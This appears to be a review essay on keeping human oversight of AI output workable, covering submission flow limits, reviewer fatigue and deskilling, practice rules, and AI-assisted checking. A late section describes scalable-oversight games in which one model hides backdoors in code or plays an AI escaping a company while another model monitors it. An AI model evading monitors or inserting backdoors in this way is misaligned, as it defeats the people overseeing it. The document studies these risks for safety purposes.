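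The assumption that matters most is that capacity grows by a fixed amount. Naito argues that extra supervisors raise capacity "only linearly or sublinearly". Twice as many reviewers may indeed do at most twice the work, but that says nothing about how fast an institution can hire. If its staff also grows by a percentage, c, each year, the time to overload becomes:

t = ln s / ln((1 + g) / (1 + c))

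If capacity compounds at 15% a year, the institution at half capacity becomes overloaded after about 5.7 years, only one year later than before. But if the growth rate of capacity, c, reaches that of the load, g, overload never comes. Hiring faster and slowing the load then both close the gap between c and g, so it no longer makes sense to treat them as different kinds of remedy, as Naito does. Growth of 30% a year would be very hard to sustain because the institution would need nearly fourteen times as many reviewers after ten years. If it charged each submitter the full cost of review, it would at least have the money, and would be limited mainly by how fast it could train people.

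Load might not compound for long either. At 30% a year it would reach 190 times its starting level after two decades, and the supply of inventions, lawsuits and people willing to file them may run out before then. Suppose load levels off at four times its starting level. The institution at half capacity would still fall behind after 4.7 years, but its capacity would catch up two years later. A flow limit would then be needed only to cover a temporary shortage.

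### Scoring submissions by counting

To limit load, an institution has to estimate how much effort a submission will take before anyone reads it. Naito proposes a score made only of things a machine can count. For a patent application these might be claims, pages and citations, and for a lawsuit the length of the complaint, the items of evidence and the legal provisions involved. The institution divides each count by the usual value for the field, weights the results according to how long past cases took, and multiplies them together. In the simplest version, with three equally weighted features:

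S = X × Y × Z

An application at the median on all three measures gets a score of 1, and one at twice the median on all three gets a score of 8. The score doesn't measure whether the content is true, new or useful. If a machine counts 61 claims as 62, anyone can correct the error by counting again, but it would take an expert to find that a machine had wrongly judged a claim to be new.

Reading an application that is twice as long in every respect probably doesn't take eight times as long, and Naito accepts that the score doesn't measure effort precisely. It is mainly meant to make the limit hard to evade. If an institution limited only the page count, an LLM could compress the text or move material into the claims, since rewriting to a limit is an ordinary task for LLMs. Because the score multiplies the features together, shrinking one helps little if another grows. Rewriting also can't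 avoid some trade-offs, because a patent with fewer claims usually protects less.

Applicants can also evade the score by splitting their applications. Suppose an applicant splits the application that scores 8 into two halves, each at the median on every feature. Each half scores 1, but examiners have the same amount to read. To prevent this, the institution also has to limit how many applications each person may file and verify who they are. Naito makes these limits the first stage of control and adds the score because people who may file only a few applications will pack more into each.

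In some fields the score would discourage things that reviewers want. Naito suggests that drug regulators count the clinical trials in an application. An application with six trials would then score higher than one with two, even though the regulator may need the extra trials to judge whether the drug is safe. The institution could give trials a low weight, but it would then be deciding which kinds of content are valuable, which the score is meant to avoid.

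### The cap and the extra pathway

The second component is a cap on total review time. The institution multiplies the number of qualified reviewers by their working hours and by the load each can properly handle in an hour. An office with 100 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for review, has 150,000 hours, enough for 7,500 applications at 20 hours each. Naito would base the cap on the institution's own records of workload and errors, leaving a margin below the point where errors start to rise.

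If reviewers' standards have drifted, as Naito suggested in March, those records would show no rise in errors and the institution would set the cap too high. It would need an independent measure, such as sentinel tasks or a second review of a random sample.

Submissions above the limit are not rejected. They enter an extra pathway, which imposes some cost on the submitter before the institution accepts them. Naito sets four requirements for any such pathway:

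- It must not judge content, since a machine might judge wrongly and a person would use up the time the cap is meant to protect.
- It must not take up more of the reviewers' time as submissions increase.
- The cost must attach to each application and to a verified person, so that nobody can spread it across anonymous accounts.
- No single action, payment or certificate may clear several applications at once.

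Patent offices that charge extra for additional claims and pages already meet the first two, according to Naito, but not the others.

Waiting in person is Naito's example of a pathway that meets all four. An applicant whose score exceeds the threshold goes to an office with an identity document, waits, and receives a passcode for one application. Staff check the applicant's identity at the start and end of the wait. The wait is T × k, where T is a base time and k is the score divided by the threshold. If T were two hours, an application scoring eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Someone can use AI to generate 100,000 applications at almost no cost, but would have to wait 100,000 separate times to file them.

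The idea comes from the economics of signalling, where a burden separates two groups because it is heavier for one of them. Someone with a single complicated invention waits once, while a mass producer waits for every filing. But the mass producer can hire people to wait. At twice the threshold, 100,000 applications would require 400,000 hours of waiting, or about 200 full-time workers for a year. If they earned $20 an hour, the wait would add $80 to the cost of each application. That would deter someone filing at random but would hardly deter a company that expects a patent to be worth thousands. Naito concedes that wealthy applicants could get through and says the aim is for filing to require time, travel and coordination instead of almost nothing.

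Waiting also makes entry harder without limiting how many people apply. If 20,000 applicants each waited to submit one application, an office with room for 7,500 would have a queue of 12,500. The wait would protect its reviewers only if the office let the queue grow. The cap protects the quality of review whatever the pathway does, and the pathway is meant to keep the queue short enough that being accepted still matters.

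### What the simulation found

Naito tested the design on simulated institutions, drawing 1,000 sets of assumptions at random and recording when load first exceeded capacity over 30 years. The simulation compared three strategies: adding review capacity alone, adding it with a limit based on a single count, and adding it with the multiplied score. Adding capacity with the multiplied score performed best in 90.8% of draws, adding it with the single-count limit in 7.6%, and adding capacity alone in 1.6%.

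Naito assumed that running flow limits would use up part of the budget, and so gave the strategies with limits slower growth in review capacity. Institutions also started with 50% to 90% of their capacity unused, which Naito describes as extremely unfavourable to flow control. By the logic of Proposition 1, this spare capacity may instead favour flow control, because it gives slower growth more time to work.

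The result depends on how quickly AI learns to evade the score, because evasion weakens the score's effect on the load. The simulation drew the time until the score lost all effect from a range of 5 to 50 years. If the draws were spread evenly, only about one in nine fell below ten years, so the simulation rarely tested quick evasion. Naito acknowledges that neither this range nor the score's assumed initial strength has any empirical basis, because nobody has yet used the design. He presents the simulation as a test of which strategy lasts longest, not a forecast.

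Evasion may start early. Naito writes that models in 2026 can already follow an instruction to minimise the score while maximising the scope of a patent's protection. Some of this would help reviewers, since an application without padding is easier to review. Harmful evasion would move difficulty into features the score doesn't count, such as dense wording, and the institution would have to keep adding features to the score. Naito concedes that submitters would eventually optimise everything countable and only the depth of the argument would distinguish good work from bad, so reviewers would have to judge content again.

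### Who would bear the costs

A 16-hour wait takes two working days. An inventor with a job, or someone caring for a relative, loses more from it than a company that sends an employee. Naito says the wait is most likely to hurt disabled people and applicants in remote regions or developing countries. Regional offices, bookings, help from proxies and remote identity checks would reduce the burden, provided each application still required its own wait. But a remote wait is easier to hand to somebody else, and relaxing the rule for people who cannot travel also relaxes it for mass producers.

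The score is also unfair to some honest applicants, because some inventions are complicated. Each feature added to the score makes evasion harder but also flags more of these applicants, so Naito wants applications over the threshold to be delayed rather than refused. Other ways of limiting submissions also have drawbacks. Deposits favour people with money, and requiring someone to vouch for each applicant could infringe the right to submit. Licensing would not stop mass production by licence holders.

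A stronger objection is that people have a right to a hearing from a court or public office. Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing. Hospitals treat everyone but not all at once, and traffic lights let every car through in turn. Before AI, a patent application took months to write, which kept the number of applications down, and institutions wrongly concluded that they had a duty to process everything promptly. If an office accepts so many submissions that it examines none of them properly, honest applicants gain little from being allowed to submit.

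The reply is more persuasive about delay in general than about this way of imposing it. Hospitals put the most serious cases first, which requires a judgement about each patient. Naito's pathway forbids judgements of content, so a long application to stop an imminent harm would wait as long as a frivolous one with the same score. Courts would probably need an exception for urgent cases, and somebody would have to decide which cases qualify. Patents raise a smaller problem because a few days can determine who filed first, but an office could solve it by recording the filing date before the wait begins.

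Many legal systems also guarantee that an office will accept an application immediately, so a compulsory wait might require new laws or changes to treaties. If only one country introduced it, applicants might file in a more lenient country, and the decision could still take effect in the stricter one if the two recognise each other's decisions. Naito defers this coordination problem and suggests that private platforms and academic journals go first, since they can change their rules without a treaty. That would produce evidence about evasion, though a journal has less to lose from a mistaken delay than a litigant.

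### Disclosure and hiring as alternatives

Some institutions ask submitters to disclose whether they used AI. Naito argues that disclosure does little for reviewers, who cannot verify the answer and so have to read every submission as if AI might have written it. OpenAI's AI-text detector, released in 2023, was only 26% accurate, and the company withdrew it. Naito raises a similar objection to using AI to check other AI's work, since somebody would have to verify the checker.

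Naito suggests instead that submitters declare how long each stage of the work took. Someone who reports three hours of reading and cites 200 works spent an average of 54 seconds on each, which is a reason to look more closely. The declaration would not affect the score, so submitters would gain little by lying. Naito declared about 92 hours in total for *Flow-by-Flow* itself and says that filling in the declaration took five minutes. However, an AI system could easily invent plausible times, so the method would mostly catch careless people. It also measures effort, and an expert who knows the literature may need very little.

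Hiring more supervisors is the more serious alternative, and Naito does not reject it. Every strategy in the simulation includes growing review capacity, and the conclusion accepts that more supervisors and double-checking are useful. In March, Naito had called limiting output the "sole policy variable" for keeping expected losses bounded and had suggested that strengthening supervision could be counterproductive. The later paper describes the flow limit as a way to gain time and calls the proposal a starting point for long-term legal reform, not a demand for immediate action. Naito expects that even this design would fail if the effort per item rose by more than about 40% a year. Institutions might then have to turn to quotas, lotteries or a temporary stop on submissions.

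How useful the delay is depends on what an institution can do with it. At the rates in the worked example, an extra three years would add 45% of the starting level to review capacity, but the load would more than double. Ordinary hiring would not close the gap, so the institution would need to train reviewers faster, check each item with less effort, or slow submissions.

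## The case for investing in human overseers

Flow limits reduce the work that reaches reviewers and treat their ability as more or less fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that people oversee AI badly because developers and employers give them poor conditions for doing it, and that overseers' needs deserve as much attention as the AI's capability.

Their paper is about AI agents. Someone who uses an agent has to get a task done and also make sure the agent does no harm along the way. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault has to follow its plan, the tools it picks, the files it changes and the reasoning it writes out, and much of this appears faster than anyone can read it. Checking only the finished work is not enough, because by then the agent may have deleted a file or published private data. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced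 developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to reinforce itself. Approval fatigue tends to persist because people who have settled into quick, intuitive judgement do not easily switch to careful analysis when a dangerous step comes up. Over time they also lose working knowledge, as Bainbridge warned. Developers may then make the problem worse by using people's approvals as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that sound confident. The paper cites other research to support parts of this loop, but it reports no experiment of its own and describes the full loop only as a possibility.

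### Changes to the software and the workplace

Agent software tends to ask users for permission often and require little thought each time. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking less often and requiring more thought. An organisation would set limits within which the agent may act freely, and use software to check whatever needs no judgement. For the remaining decisions, the user would have to, for example, record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation or say what evidence would change that view.

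The agent would also finish a related set of changes and show them together, which seems to conflict with Naito's ban on approving several outputs at once. The two rules suit different work. Changes to one program are easier to understand together, but different patients' notes are unrelated, and a doctor who approves ten of them with one click has probably not read them.

Employers would have to change working conditions too. The paper recommends breaks, shifts and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, along with regular practice at doing the job without AI. It also recommends that no one who gains from an approval should give it, and that employers drop targets that reward people for approving more. To detect nominal review, employers could plant known errors or watch for signs such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues concede that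 this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows the software times each review can leave the page open without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and because agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to learn it. Showing that would take a study that followed the same users for months. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because using them takes the same attention and judgement that heavy use of AI wears down.

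A more far-reaching objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a fair answer to a prediction about AI in general, but it is weaker for a particular task on which an AI system already makes fewer errors than its reviewer.

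### Testing the remedies

Experiments support some of these remedies better than others. The review by Romeo and Conti that Naito cites offers little support for explanations and feedback. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that explanations may not help because many are approximations that software computes after the prediction. A persuasive one can therefore raise a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

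Training alone does not seem to be enough either. The same review describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received ordinary LLM suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have limited the damage. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Teaching people to distrust machines may therefore miss part of the problem, which is that advice is hard to set aside once someone has seen it.

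Forced reflection looks more promising. It makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by hiding the answer until they have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce overreliance. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike them, which gives software companies a reason to leave them out. Reflection also takes time. In the earlier clinic example, if reviewers needed two more minutes per summary to form their own view, checking 4,000 summaries would take 267 hours instead of 133, and the clinic has only 60. Forced reflection therefore suits a few high-stakes decisions better than routine review, and even in those decisions reviewers might learn to enter a token answer.

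### Does unaided skill fade?

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer still knows how to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then switched it on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

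The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so something else may have changed between the two. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that critics dispute that AI caused it and that the paper carries a correction restoring an omitted variable. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per hundred colonoscopies, so they seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

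Another possible explanation is that the doctors had shifted their attention elsewhere. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on the AI's prompts may concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, and recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, the researchers who ran the original study called it "hypothesis-generating".

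Later studies have not found the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before the AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths.

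*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving at colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors' performance can change over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The effect could be a habit of waiting for the AI's prompt. An experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* shows that prompts can strongly influence people while they are using AI. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same kind of images with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed,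 their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

The right remedy depends on whether doctors lose skill or merely wait for prompts. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If they were losing skill, that much unaided practice was not enough to preserve it. If they were waiting for prompts, more practice might not help, and the frequent switching between assisted and unassisted work that Mitchell and colleagues recommend could even add to the problem.

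Patients may still be better off with AI. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it may have weakened the skills of doctors in the control group. Comparing separate sites largely avoids this problem. Any loss of skill would harm patients whose doctor has to work without the AI.

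The risk may be greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites two studies of learners. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code on their own. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing access they scored below classmates who had never used it.

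### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises aviation's longer record of the same problem. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flying needs. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to build manual flying into routine operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

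Some rules require operators to keep practising. A US airline pilot may fly a type of aircraft only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

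An industry can require practice, but having a rule is weak evidence that the amount required is right. A pilot can meet the takeoff rule and do little manual flying between takeoffs. Gan and Gan would start from the share of errors that people must be able to catch without automation, and regularly test those people on cases with known answers. Some employers that use AI have also begun to require practice. Singh and colleagues report that institutions make staff handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, and that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using it.

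### Why a better checker can weaken human skill

Employers may let their workers' skill decline even if they bear the full cost of every mistake. Gan and Gan show this with a model of an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. Both contribute information, but extra information usually raises the detection rate by less when the organisation already has plenty. Skilled people therefore add less when the checker is better, as long as it is working. Keeping up their skill also takes time, because they have to practise by doing some work by hand that AI would do faster, so the organisation knowingly accepts the loss of skill.

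The table shows three such organisations after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. They differ only in how good the checker is, and all three start rebuilding their skills as soon as it fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
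| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Under their formula, skill adds little when the checker is good. The organisation with the strongest checker catches about 99.3% of errors, and would catch about 99.9% if it kept as much skill as the organisation with the weakest checker. With the weakest checker, the same difference in skill raises detection from about 53% to 87%.

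The strongest checker is still the best on average. An organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest, even though the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time in the model. During those outages, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 23.0%.

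Gan and Gan therefore distinguish between keeping average losses low and guaranteeing a minimum level of detection at all times. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection in any outage would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest checker. Its costs would still be about a third lower than those of the organisation with the intermediate checker. The organisation has to build up its reviewers' skill before an outage. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and 10% of skill fades each period, reviewers need 37% more skill than the minimum when the outage begins. The organisation could also temporarily accept more false alarms. If its reviewers flagged 20% of sound items instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage rather than 21.5%.

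These figures come from a simulation with illustrative numbers. The mechanism also requires that the checker can substitute for human skill. A tool that instead makes expert judgement more useful could give the organisation a reason to keep more of it. The model covers only outages that somebody has noticed. If the checker stops catching one kind of error and nobody notices, nobody starts to rebuild the human skill, although regular tests of the checker could reveal the failure.

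### The reliability paradox

Singh and colleagues derive how much involvement would keep a worker's skill constant. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls the result the reliability paradox. In the model, skill fades at a rate γ on work that people leave to the AI. They learn at a rate φ, but only from cases in which the AI fails, which are a share π of the total. If h is the share of cases that people work themselves, learning balances loss when:

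φπh = γ(1 − h)

Solving for h gives:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If γ is a tenth of φ, people have to handle 17% of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, 50% when it fails in one case in ten, and 91% when it fails in one case in a hundred. When the AI fails less often, people have fewer failures to learn from, so they have to handle more cases themselves to stay able to take over. For radiology, Bauer assumes a 10% failure rate and a much faster loss of skill, which raises the share people have to handle to 92%. Bauer presents these inputs as rough orders of magnitude.

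Firms may do the opposite of what the formula requires. In Singh and colleagues' basic model, a firm values its workers' skill only for the times when the AI fails, so it involves them less as failures become rarer. Competition for staff can change this, because workers prefer jobs that build their skills. But it may also shift firms' main effort from their least skilled workers to their most skilled.

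The steep rise in h depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan without help surely gets some practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. Bauer considers a version in which people also learn from actively checking correct output. The table applies this version to the example in which γ is a tenth of φ.

| AI failure rate | Share to work if only failures teach | If correct cases teach a tenth as much | If correct cases teach half as much |
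|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |

If people learn half as much from cases the AI gets right as from cases it gets wrong, the requirement hardly depends on how reliable the AI is. Bauer thinks they learn much less than that, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did so badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But that experiment measured how far bad advice misleads people, not how much they learn by checking good advice, which Bauer considers the most valuable quantity to measure.

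The formula also assumes that people notice the failures. Bauer takes the failure rate for programming from studies of security flaws in AI-written code, and a reviewer might never notice many of those flaws. In the first example of missed errors, reviewers caught 40 errors before the AI improved and 20 afterwards, so they had half as many to learn from even though volume had quadrupled.

### Can practice keep up with volume?

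A practice rule can require a fixed amount of practice from each person or require that a share of all work be done by hand. The rules for pilots and reactor operators require a fixed amount, which stays the same however much the AI produces. The reliability formula gives a share, so the amount of manual work grows with the total workload. If an office can handle 1,000 cases a month by hand and has to handle half of all cases that way, it cannot accept more than 2,000. If the share is 91%, it cannot accept more than about 1,100. A strict proportional rule would therefore limit how many cases the office could accept, and the limit would fall as the AI became more reliable.

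A fixed amount of practice is probably the better starting point. Recent practice predicts pilots' skill, and Singh and colleagues hold each worker's load constant, so their formula doesn't cover growing volume. But fixed practice still takes time from review. Seven 8-hour shifts are about 11% of a full-time worker's quarter. If the clinic with 60 hours of review time set aside 11% for practice, its reviewers could check about 1,600 of the 4,000 summaries each month instead of 1,800.

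Suppose the reviewers catch half of the errors in the summaries they check. Practice would have to raise that figure above about 56% for them to catch more errors in total. An improvement large enough to reverse the fall in the Polish study would raise it to about 63%, and they would catch 13% more errors overall. If volume then grew by 30% a year with the same number of reviewers, the share of all errors they caught would return to its starting level in less than six months. Where volume has a natural limit, as with discharge notes, the gain would last as long as they kept practising.

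## The case for letting AI and proof checkers do the checking

Practice helps reviewers catch more errors, but not read many more outputs. Some researchers would therefore have machines do much of the checking. They think rising capability can lower the burden of oversight, because an AI system that gets better at writing summaries or software should also get better at finding the mistakes in them.

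Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term amplified oversight because "scalable" can also refer to checking a large number of outputs. By amplified oversight, they mean that AI helps a person judge work that the person could not judge well alone. Checking a large number of outputs is a separate problem. A clinic with 4,000 summaries to check has staff who could judge any one of them but don't have time to judge them all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods in production.

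### Three experiments with AI assistance

Jain and colleagues tested amplified oversight on fact-checking. They asked people and an AI fact-checker whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of several people was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

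The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on these harder sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Evidence alone probably misleads less because readers can assess a quotation without first seeing the AI's conclusion.

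With this evidence, people's majority votes on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, so people and AI together made about 30% fewer errors than the AI alone. However, this did not save much human effort, because five or six ratings per sentence came to roughly 1,400 to 1,700 ratings, almost enough to rate all 1,918 sentences once. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that people hadn't checked because the AI was confident about them.

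The benefit of assistance also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people working alone judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly on average. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included science questions, long documents and tests of whether people could detect deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of human participants was right 49.9% of the time. Sending uncertain items to people raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which the study was too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even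 perfect choices about which items to send could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were, and on the deception tasks it did not predict them at all.

On items where the AI was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as overreliance. But accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, so the result is better evidence that the explanations and answers failed to improve error detection than that they caused new errors. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better.

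In another condition, the AI split each item into smaller questions, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with long documents but not with deception. For example, when given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether anyone was being deceptive.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found a clearer benefit. A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented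 the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant, which gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to highlighted passages in the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. In 18 reviews where the amount requested was inconsistent with the original complaint, assisted students caught 17 of the errors and unassisted students caught 11. Assisted students also caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

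In this study, detection improved while effort per item fell, as supporters of machine checking would predict. Students saved the most time when they had to search many pages for one fact, since checking a highlighted date is faster than finding it. Court staff have more experience than the students but less time per case, so the benefit to them could be larger or smaller. If they saved the same share of time, they could review about 35% more cases in the same hours. But debt buyers who use AI to file more lawsuits could use up that saving, or the court could cut staff instead of checking more carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, which may forgo feasible oversight because of its cost.

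### What happens as the capability gap grows

In these experiments, nobody had instructed the AI assistant to mislead its users. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case, using a series of games in which one AI model, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight by another, the "Guard". In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges them. In Wargames, a model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company while another monitors it.

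The researchers gave each model an Elo score, the type of rating used for chess players, for its skill in each role. The Guard's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

If the Houdini's score, E_H, equals the Guard's score, E_G, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, estimated from a public ranking of chatbots. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guard more than the Houdini, which supports the claim that better AI makes a better checker. In Backdoor Code, it improved the Houdini more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, rather than because they hid it better.

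Even so, oversight generally gets harder as the gap widens between the overseeing model and the one it oversees. One possible remedy is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the researchers calculated that a chain with the best number of steps would succeed 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and people would often have found the backdoors obvious.

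Later work suggests that debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but produced no consistent gain across the AI judges.

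*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes theoretical versions of debate in which an efficient algorithm does the verification and needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim. These protocols would take much less human time, so they could help people check more claims as well as harder ones, if ordinary questions can be put into the form the protocols require.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to do

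A proof checker can verify the work of a far more capable system. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language that rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Its users do not have to understand how the proof works. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs. According to the presentation *Lean*, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

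AI has made this kind of checking much cheaper. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, far more than anyone could review. Writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost of formal verification has fallen by a factor of about 10,000.

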